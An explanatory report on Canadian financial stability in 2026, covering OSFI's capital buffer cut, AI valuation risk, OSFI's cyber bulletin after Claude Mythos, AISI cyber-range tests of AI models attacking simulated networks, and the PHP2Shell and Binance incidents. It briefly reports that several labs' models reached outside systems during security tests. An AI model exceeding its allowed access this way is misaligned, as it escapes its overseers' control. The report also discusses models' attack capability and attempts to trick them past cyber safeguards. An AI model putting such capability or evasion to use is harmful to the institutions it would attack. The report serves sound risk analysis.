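Other central bankers made similar warnings that month. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, saw a danger if markets had overvalued AI's returns or if profits came late, but he also credited AI investment with supporting Britain's economy, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Boris Vujcic, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that a change of mind about AI could lead to sudden, heavy losses. He was particularly concerned about households with savings in investment funds, according to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026). Two days later, the ECB judged that banks were well placed to absorb shocks but that some non-bank firms were more vulnerable, as EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and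 debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reported.

Canadian households are similarly vulnerable. Their net worth rose over the year to May despite a weaker housing market, mainly because share prices went up. A fall in AI shares would erase those gains when many homeowners have less home equity to fall back on.

Lenders can also lose money if AI succeeds. Software companies' shares fell earlier in 2026 because investors feared that AI would replace their products, and the Bank of Canada found that this had already caused stress in private credit, which lends heavily to such companies. A bank's loans to data centres wouldn't necessarily offset its losses on loans to software firms, because AI could put those firms out of business and still earn too little to repay the cost of the data centres.

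None of the warnings is a forecast that prices will fall, and central banks have a poor record of timing such falls. But Canadian banks have an interest in the boom continuing. Chouiekh (2026) reported on 4 December in *Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada’s biggest banks* that AI financing was among the subjects that dominated the six largest banks' latest earnings calls, and that the banks hoped to profit from it while managing the lending risks.

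### Why OSFI cut the Domestic Stability Buffer

On 19 June 2026, less than four months before it warned that risk had intensified, OSFI reduced the capital it expects the six largest banks to hold. It lowered the Domestic Stability Buffer from 3.5% of risk-weighted assets to 3%, which reduced the total core capital it expects from 11.5% to 11%. The buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times so that OSFI can release it in bad ones.

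For a bank with $600 billion of risk-weighted assets, the half-percentage-point reduction lowers the core capital it needs from $69 billion to $66 billion. The bank can put the $3 billion difference, which it already holds, to other uses. At $11 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets, that is enough to support about $27 billion of additional business loans, if each counts at full weight. If the bank makes the loans or returns the money to shareholders, it will have $3 billion less to absorb losses in the next recession.

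OSFI said the six banks held about $74 billion above the new level. Wealth Professional's headline, *OSFI cuts stability buffer, freeing $74 billion for Canada's big banks*, overstates the effect of the cut by attributing the whole amount to it. The banks' average ratio was 13.5%, so the $74 billion corresponds to 2.5 percentage points. The cut accounted for half a point, or roughly $15 billion, and the banks already had the rest.

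OSFI cut the buffer mainly to help the economy adapt. Routledge (2026), in *OSFI Domestic Stability Buffer (DSB) Announcement*, said that changes in trade, geopolitics and technology had created opportunities in defence, infrastructure, resources and advanced technologies, and that he expected banks to finance them. Reuters' *Canada's banking regulator lowers stability buffer for big banks* (2026) noted that the federal government wanted more investment in several of the same areas, including AI. Routledge also argued that each extra dollar of capital adds less safety than the last and holds back lending more.

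OSFI had changed its view of how much capital was enough, but the banks had not become stronger. When OSFI left the buffer at 3.5% in December 2025, their capital averaged 13.6%, according to MPA's *Regulator signaled confidence in big banks even as household debt stayed elevated*, slightly more than in June.

In June, OSFI said that vulnerabilities were still elevated but that delinquencies, unemployment and credit losses were within historically normal ranges, Wealth Professional reported. On that reasoning, the cut and the October warning are compatible, since banks can be strong enough to withstand greater risks. The Bank of Canada's stress test supports OSFI's position, because the large banks came through a simulated severe recession without losing regulatory capital. Much of the October warning also concerned cyber attacks and failing suppliers, and half a point of capital would do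 little to protect banks against either.

The June capital cut and the October warning are harder to reconcile on the economic risks. Banks hold capital to absorb bad loans and market losses, and OSFI said in October that geopolitical and economic forces had intensified risk since the spring. The IMF's warning, the higher estimates for mortgage renewals and Ontario's arrears are further evidence of higher risk. OSFI also named AI among the opportunities it wanted banks to finance, two months after noting that doubts about debt-funded AI investment had shaken markets. The cut is best understood as a bet that new lending will strengthen the economy by more than the lost capital weakens the banks. That may well be right, but it had become harder to defend by October.

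OSFI has also left itself little room to raise the buffer again. When it lowered the buffer, it cut the top of the permitted range from 4% to 3%, so the buffer is already at its maximum. OSFI says it can adjust the level whenever conditions warrant, but any increase would require changing the range again.

OSFI reviews the buffer every June and December. By 4 December, it had announced no December change. OSFI's *Media advisory* (2026), issued that day, announced a speech by Routledge on 8 December. The speech's advertised theme of competition and growth gives little reason to expect a higher buffer.

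## The April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos

Even a well-capitalized bank can run software that attackers can break into. That risk became more pressing on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but set up Project Glasswing to let selected companies use it to look for flaws in their own products before similar models became widely available.

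### The April meetings

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and other US banks that regulators consider systemically important. They had called the meeting to make sure that the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, but some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system.

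Canadian officials and bankers met three days later, on Friday 10 April, through the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group. The Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* describes the group as a partnership between government and industry that runs crisis simulations and coordinates the response to major operational failures. Its members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the Department of Finance and OSFI. A person familiar with the meeting said executives shared information and did not discuss any active or imminent attack, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). OSFI told Bloomberg it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines.

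The Bank of Canada confirmed the meeting the following Monday. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic* that Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, said that day he would meet Anthropic's leaders. By 17 April, finance officials were discussing Mythos on the sidelines of the IMF's spring meetings in Washington. Macklem said there that nobody yet knew Mythos's full implications and that it was not a one-off event, according to Lord (2026). The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it a "test case" for how governments respond to new technology.

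### The email and the bulletin

Most of the 400-odd institutions that OSFI supervises don't belong to the resiliency group. On 29 April, OSFI emailed a wider audience of chief technology officers, chief information security officers and chief risk officers at banks and insurers. Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request and reported on it in July. OSFI wrote that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". It also introduced "this bulletin", a set of sound practices based on its existing guidance. Officials redacted the rest of the email.

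Institutions therefore had the bulletin's advice, in some form, by 29 April, but it is less clear when the public could read it. OSFI dates the version on its website only "April 2026", and two details suggest that it may have gone online later. Officials had little reason to redact advice that was already public, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, wrote on 14 July that OSFI's recommendations were still partly hidden. Neither detail is conclusive, since Stanciuc may have overlooked the web page and the redacted passages may have contained something else.

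This bulletin is easy to confuse with *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which OSFI posted on Monday 13 July, after Reuters sent its questions. The July bulletin deals with institutions' own use of AI and mentions that OSFI had raised the risks of frontier models "earlier this year".

The other document, ITSAP.10.050, is guidance on frontier AI from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal government's technical authority on cyber security. OSFI lists it under the centre's name, and the centre identifies it as its own in *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault mistakenly credits it to OSFI in *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* (2026).

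The mistake could matter to a bank because the centre's advice goes further than OSFI's. The centre's *Frontier artificial intelligence* recommends that organisations consider checking for patches daily, accept more risk in testing them and spend less time on tests before installing them. It also says operators of critical infrastructure may need to prepare for long periods cut off from the internet. OSFI suggests faster testing but doesn't tell banks to accept more risk. A bank that mistook the centre's guidance for OSFI's might think its supervisor had approved lighter testing, and then have to explain any resulting outage to OSFI.

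When Reuters asked about the email, OSFI replied that it takes a "technology-neutral" approach and focuses on how institutions manage risk. Yet it had named a commercial product, which Stanciuc points out is unusual for a regulator. Naming Mythos probably got busy executives' attention, but it could also have left them thinking that the danger came from one model that few people could use. But within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber abilities, and in July, according to McCarthy Tétrault, Anthropic made a version of Mythos generally available under the name Fable 5.

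### Why OSFI worries about time

Once a software company publishes a patch, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *AI & cybersecurity*, by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warns that attackers with AI will use published patches to target everyone who has not yet installed them. Banks used to have days or weeks to install patches. OSFI's central argument in the bulletin is that frontier models take away much of that time, and that banks may not have built their methods for patching and responding to attacks to work that fast.

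Shared software makes the problem larger because one exploit may work against many banks. OSFI expects "near-simultaneous exploitation" to become more likely among institutions that scan for flaws periodically and patch on fixed dates. IMF staff consider this the main threat to financial stability. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that AI matters more for spreading familiar attacks faster and across more targets than for inventing new kinds.

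Faster patching carries a risk of outages, and OSFI warns that it can also strain the companies that supply banks. A software supplier has to find the flaw, write a repair and help all its customers install it. If it can't keep its ordinary services running at the same time, a bank could lose a critical service without being attacked.

OSFI's bulletin gives no figures for how much time banks have lost, but economists at the Bank for International Settlements offer some indirect evidence. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) counted newly reported critical software flaws, those with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. They found about seven a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They caution that the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people are looking for flaws.

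Adrian and colleagues cite data going back to 2018 that show attackers were taking less time to exploit a flaw after its disclosure even before Mythos. In a growing share of cases, attackers use the flaw on or before the day it becomes public. OSFI's claim that the time is shrinking is well supported, but the bulletin doesn't establish how much of the change is due to frontier AI.

### How the delay affects a bank's exposure

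A simple calculation shows why a bank's patching schedule can stop working even if the bank does nothing differently. Suppose it installs patches every T days, and a working exploit appears t days after a flaw becomes public. If t is less than T:

average exposure = (T − t)² ÷ 2T

Exposure here means the number of days when attackers have an exploit and the bank has not patched. The formula assumes that disclosure is equally likely on any day of the bank's cycle and that a patch is ready by the next patch day. The wait for that day is therefore equally likely to be any length from 0 to T days. If the wait is shorter than t, the bank patches before attackers have an exploit. The chance that it is longer is (T − t) ÷ T, and in those cases the bank is exposed for (T − t) ÷ 2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives the formula.

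| Days between patches (T) | Days until an exploit appears (t) | Chance of being exposed | Average exposure, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 97% | 14.0 |
| 7 | 1 | 86% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 1.6 |

If the bank patches monthly, its average exposure rises from less than two days to two weeks when exploits arrive after one day instead of 20. Weekly patching removes most of the increase. The bank would have to patch about every five days to return to its original exposure.

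The number of flaws matters too. Suppose that 1% of the critical flaws reported worldwide affect the bank's software, and that attackers write an exploit for each. If ten flaws are reported worldwide each day and the average exposure is 1.7 days, the bank has an average of 0.17 exploitable flaws open, so on most days it has none. At 20 flaws a day and 14 days of exposure, the average is 2.8. Weekly patching reduces this to about 0.5, still three times the original level.

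Faster patching also increases the risk of outages. If each round of patches has a 1% chance of causing a serious outage, a bank that patches monthly can expect one about every eight years, and one that patches every five days can expect one about every 16 months. In practice each round would be smaller and perhaps safer, so the risk might increase less than this.

All these inputs are invented. A real bank will be exposed for fewer days if it installs urgent patches outside its normal schedule, and for longer if it has old systems that staff are afraid to change or a supplier that takes weeks to produce a patch. If attackers find the flaw first, the bank is exposed even before disclosure, and no patching schedule can prevent that. The calculation also treats every exposed day as equally dangerous, although most exposed banks won't be attacked on most days.

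### What OSFI suggests

Patching can't solve the whole problem, so most of the bulletin's measures deal with what happens before a patch is ready or after an attacker gets in.

| Problem | What institutions can consider |
|---|---|
| Executives learn about threats too late to act | Give boards and senior managers timely information; add AI to existing risk assessments; decide who is accountable for AI and what it may do on its own |
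| Exploits appear before the next patch day | Test and install patches faster and more often |
| Staff don't know which systems contain a flaw | Keep an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind critical operations and replace what is out of date |
| No patch can go in yet | Divide the network into sections and restrict access between them |
| AI helps attackers impersonate colleagues | Use logins that resist phishing and verify internal messages cryptographically |
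| Attacks move faster than staff can read alerts | Use AI to spot unusual behaviour, rank alerts and automate some responses |
| Nobody knows whether the defences would hold | Stage AI-enabled attacks against the bank's own systems and prepare for faster incidents |
| Frequent updates cause outages | Simplify how changes are approved and tested; rehearse recovery from backups |
| Suppliers can't keep up | Monitor how well they cope with faster repairs |

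Several of the other measures depend on the inventory. A large bank may have thousands of programs, some decades old, and it can't quickly repair a flawed component if nobody knows where it is.

Dividing the network is probably the best protection against undiscovered flaws, because it limits how far an intruder can get. Adrian and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the part of a network they first entered to other parts. Staff who start closing off systems after an alarm may be too late, so the barriers have to be in place already. In the same data, the vast majority of attacks involved no malicious software, and intruders moved through authorised routes. Patches do little against someone who logs in with a stolen password, so OSFI has good reason to include stronger logins in a bulletin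 mostly about software flaws.

OSFI wants banks to automate part of their response, but it also wants people to oversee high-impact decisions. These aims can conflict when a decision is urgent, such as disconnecting a payment system, which may have to happen within minutes. Waiting for approval could let the attack spread, but letting software decide could shut down a bank's own payments over a false alarm. OSFI leaves each bank to decide how to weigh these risks, and it sets no target for how quickly to patch. That flexibility makes sense for institutions as different as a global bank and a small fraternal insurer, but it makes it harder to tell whether any of them has done enough.

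The advice on suppliers is the weakest. A bank can monitor a cloud company but may not be able to make it patch faster, and switching to another may take years. OSFI can't do much about this through a bulletin, since it doesn't supervise those companies.

OSFI and its partners returned to the subject over the following months. On 24 June, two days after a joint statement by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged Canadian organisations to act on the risks of frontier AI. OSFI's *Save the date* (2026) advertised a 20-minute session for institutions on 24 September, at which OSFI and the centre would explain how to prepare for these threats.

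### How Canadian banks responded

Canadian banks have said little in public. In April, the Canadian Bankers Association, their lobby group, told Bloomberg that banks manage AI risks through existing regulatory requirements and internal frameworks. In July, it told Reuters that banks had invested heavily in protecting the financial system and were complying with OSFI's requirements on cyber risk and incident reporting. Neither statement addresses OSFI's concern that existing methods are too slow.

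Bruce Ross, who heads Royal Bank of Canada's AI group, said in June that attack methods can emerge as soon as someone identifies a new flaw, so organisations have to respond rapidly. He said the industry was "building our own AI defences" and would keep doing so. OSFI makes a similar argument in the bulletin, warning of a widening gap between attackers who use frontier AI and institutions that don't use AI to defend themselves.

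Getting access to the best models was harder. On 14 April the Globe and Mail columnist Andrew Willis argued that Royal Bank and its rivals should seek access to Mythos, according to Stockwatch's *Globe says RBC, rivals should seek access to Mythos* (2026). Among large American banks, JPMorgan Chase was already a Glasswing partner, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were testing the model internally. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, said on an earnings call that his bank was working with Mythos to improve its defences, CIO Dive reported. The Canadian government said that it had access to Glasswing, but in July Reuters could not establish which Canadian banks, if any, were using Mythos.

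A bank without Mythos still benefited if its software suppliers had it, because they could fix their products for every customer. But suppliers could not search the programs a bank had written for itself. Canadian banks that had to wait for general release would have started searching their own programs with Mythos about three months after their American competitors.

Outsiders can't judge whether the April warning changed anything, because banks don't publish details of their defences. They have good reason not to, so their silence isn't evidence that they did nothing. The most useful figure would be the average time banks took to install critical patches before and after April, which OSFI could publish for the whole industry without exposing any one bank.

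### Whether defenders gain more

A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, who can then repair them first. The owner also has advantages that an attacker usually lacks, including the full source code and permission to test it. For example, Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes by the developers of the Firefox web browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the supply of serious flaws is limited, a few years of intensive repair could make software much safer. It is unclear whether the supply is limited, because better models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

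AI can also help after the search for flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*, published with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists faster detection, response and recovery, and less repetitive work for staff, among the benefits. OSFI seems to agree, since it suggested in July that institutions use frontier models themselves to decide which flaws to repair first and to speed up patching.

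The main counterargument is that cheaper tools can favour attackers even if attackers and defenders adopt them at the same pace. Aldasoro and colleagues reach this conclusion because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. They estimate that a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000 in computing, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, although a cheaper model may fail more often. They add that a company may spend too little on finding flaws because much of the benefit goes to others who use the same code.

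Adrian and colleagues doubt that AI defences will fully offset the danger. Such defences need good data, systems that work together and sound governance, which not every firm has. The AI tools can also give attackers a new target.

The Firefox figures are also less reassuring for banks. A browser can update itself on millions of computers overnight, but a bank has to test each patch against old systems that handle people's money. Six times as many fixes from a supplier could mean far more patches to install, and each one points attackers to the flaw it fixes. Software companies may well stay ahead of attackers while their slower customers fall behind, at least for the first few years. How well banks keep up probably depends less on who has the better model than on how quickly they can install patches without breaking anything.

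## Tests and attacks that show what AI can do to computer networks

In its warning about cyber risk, OSFI assumes that AI models can do more than find software flaws. To rob or disable a bank, an attacker has to get from one flawed program to the systems that hold money or data, which takes many steps and much improvisation. The best outside evidence that models can do this comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that tests frontier models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges.

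### The April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI began with short challenges in which a model has to break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests only one skill, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

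Ten attempts is a small sample, and the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The exact rate matters less if nobody is watching the network, because an attacker can try again. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks once somebody had given it access. The test range, The Last Ones, had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and did not penalise the model for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. When OSFI emailed the banks on 29 April, these tests gave it good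 evidence about small companies with poor security but little about large banks.

In May a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, solving The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether that was a lasting change or a single jump.

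### The December 2026 tests on a hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it has three separate sections, a dedicated machine for administrators, protected internal traffic and intrusion-detection software on its computers. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance.

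In its earlier ranges, AISI planted a way in for the models to find. This time it planted none, as it explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), so a model had to discover a weakness that the designers and reviewers had missed.

| Range | Results published | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
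| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Zero Energy counts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. It could still fail in future runs, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time.

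GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Aldasoro and colleagues had estimated that a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing. The targets and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but costs were clearly falling while the targets got harder.

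AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its own safety framework, and AISI said its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy resembles the second description but offers much less support for the first, since AISI tested one simulated network and no real critical systems.

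### What the tests imply for a defended bank

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. In OpenAI's tests with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't translate easily into the odds of stopping an attack. A criminal can reword a refused request, but a long intrusion needs the model to keep cooperating, and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely. Attackers could also use a model whose developer never installed safeguards.

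An error in the setup of AISI's range let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into internet-facing computers. The tests therefore don't show that the models could have got in from the internet. They are still a concern for banks, because intruders often start with a stolen password.

Several other conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real network. Its software lacked patches from September onwards, and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. Other conditions may have made it harder. The range was small and tidy, with none of the forgotten old systems that banks accumulate over decades, and it had no real employees for an attacker to deceive. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use, so its results are of little use for judging a bank's cloud defences. AISI added that a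 human guide, better supporting software or a bigger budget could have improved the models' results.

The missing defenders matter most. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI system to respond to an alarm. A large bank has people watching its network day and night. A simple model shows how much that could change. Suppose the bank has the same chance, d, of noticing the intruder and throwing it out in each hour. Then for an attack that needs H hours:

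chance that the attack finishes = (1 − d)^H

| Chance of stopping the attack each hour | 5.3 hours (fastest run) | 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | Almost zero |

The hourly chances are invented, and the calculation assumes that the attack would otherwise always succeed. It still shows that speed matters much more against a defended bank than in AISI's test, where both Astra models got a perfect score. If the bank has a 5% chance of stopping the intruder each hour, the newer model is four times as likely to finish as the older one. At 10% an hour, about one in five attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed, and all five would cost less than $1,000 in total. A real bank would close the route after catching the first attempt, but the attacker could try it on another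 bank.

A security team may also fail to notice an intrusion. CISA, the American cyber security agency, sent testers to attack two organisations that run critical infrastructure, and they gained control of central systems at both. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), one security team detected and contained the first intrusion, while the other noticed nothing, which corresponds to an hourly chance of detection close to zero in the table.

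The NCSC responded to AISI's results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." That seems right for banks. A bank with good monitoring is better off than Zero Energy was, but it can no longer assume that a well-designed network will keep intruders out if nobody is watching for them.

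### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October, less than two weeks after OSFI's fall update, the developers of the programming language PHP released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had nicknamed PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a website's server. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. In April, OSFI had described this kind of emergency, in which software that almost everyone shares has a serious flaw.

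For at least one of the two PHP flaws, AI's main contribution was to help show how dangerous a known problem was. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, traced that flaw back to a security audit in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Its engineers could not agree on a repair that wouldn't break other software, and work kept stalling because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. In 2026 researchers examined PHP with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 11 August the security company Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI and two other security companies also found them. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell*.

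The developers worked on the fix in private for ten weeks but failed to keep it secret in the last few days. Rumours spread on social media, Calif accidentally published a revealing video, and the foundation accused another company, which had received the fix early, of releasing it before the agreed time. Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline.

The aftermath was milder than many had feared. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that dozens of experts said most of the exploits in circulation worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. However, Amazon found attempts from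 as early as 17 October, four days before the fix came out.

Successful attacks came later and in small numbers. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six by 29 October. Another company, Dream, said that suspected Chinese attackers had used the flaws to break into servers affiliated with the US government (Greig, 2026). SC Media UK's headline in late October was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

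The episode is decent evidence for the hopeful view of how AI affects attackers and defenders. AI helped defenders find the flaws in time to write a patch, and attackers did not carry out a mass break-in within the first week, even with leaked details and enormous publicity. It is weaker evidence that the danger has passed, because one survey found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive the patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched, so attackers could keep working on those for years.

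Banks also suffered disruption without a successful attack. Japan's banks went offline during the scare, though officials there had seen no break-in at the time. Customers who can't reach their money probably care little whether an attack or a precaution cut them off. On this evidence, OSFI's worry about hurried responses to flaws in shared software looks well founded, perhaps more so than its worry about the attacks themselves.

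### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element in the attack was Binance's own AI tool. In his view, the thieves needed no AI for the other steps.

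If Segal is right, a patient group with older methods could have carried out most of the theft in 2020, so the largest loss of the autumn is almost no evidence about whether frontier models make attackers more capable. It does support a different part of OSFI's warning, that a company adds to its own risk when it gives AI tools access to important systems. That risk is a matter for the controls on banks' own AI. But Segal's argument doesn't rule out that the thieves used AI for the other steps, even if they didn't need it. They could have used a model to write convincing messages or prepare for the interviews, and it might have left no trace.

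Banks can limit such a theft better than a crypto exchange can, because they can delay large payments and sometimes recall them, whereas nobody can reverse a completed cryptocurrency transfer. A loss of $6.3 billion would take about one percentage point off the core capital ratio of a bank with $600 billion of risk-weighted assets. Canada's largest banks had enough capital to absorb that on average, since they held 2.5 points more than OSFI expected in June.

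### Attacks on other organisations, and in Canada

Apart from these two cases, many more software flaws came to light during most of 2026, but there were few extra attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in cyber attacks. In early November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that developers of the Linux operating system's core had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

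Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers had used AI agents in incidents at organisations in several sectors, often running them on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October.

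The early and late November statements can both be true. If criminals who already attack companies switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks go up while the total stays about the same. Organisations also take weeks to investigate and report an intrusion, so the November figures may reflect a change already under way in September. The word "marked" is also no more exact than OSFI's "intensified".

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses used in these attacks was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents. The AI agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. These attacks were very different from the patient research that AISI watched on Zero Energy. Most criminals in late 2026 seem to have been using AI to search large numbers of systems for ones with poor basic security.

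Some of the clearest cases of AI breaking into real systems were accidents. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These cases reduce doubt about whether simulation results carry over to real networks, but only for badly protected ones.

OSFI's April statement about attackers using AI tools matches what the NCSC saw in Britain. It gave no figures, so it supports OSFI's claim that AI is raising the risk but doesn't show by how much. Cases abroad don't show this either, because Canadian banks may be better or worse protected than the organisations attacked there.

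AI's effect on fraud would be difficult to measure even with complete official statistics. A customer who sends money to a caller imitating a relative can report the loss, but often can't tell whether a person or a computer produced the voice. Total fraud losses can rise because of AI or because criminals recruited more callers, and the total doesn't show which. To help judge OSFI's warning, a figure would have to separate attempted fraud from successful fraud, and banks' losses from their customers' losses.

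### Why capability and losses can diverge

AISI's tests measure one link in a longer chain. Very roughly:

yearly losses from theft = attempts × chance of getting in × chance of turning access into money × average amount taken

Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals make 1,000 serious attempts to break into banks in a year. They get in 2% of the time, steal money in 10% of those cases and take an average of $5 million per theft, so the banks lose $10 million. If AI then makes break-ins ten times as likely, but banks introduce stricter checks on large payments that cut the chance of getting money out from 10% to 1%, the banks still lose $10 million, so the tenfold rise in capability would not be visible in their losses.

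A single theft at Binance caused an enormous loss, even though the attackers used mostly familiar methods. One theft of that size can hide any trend in a year's figures, so losses are a poor guide to how capable attackers have become.

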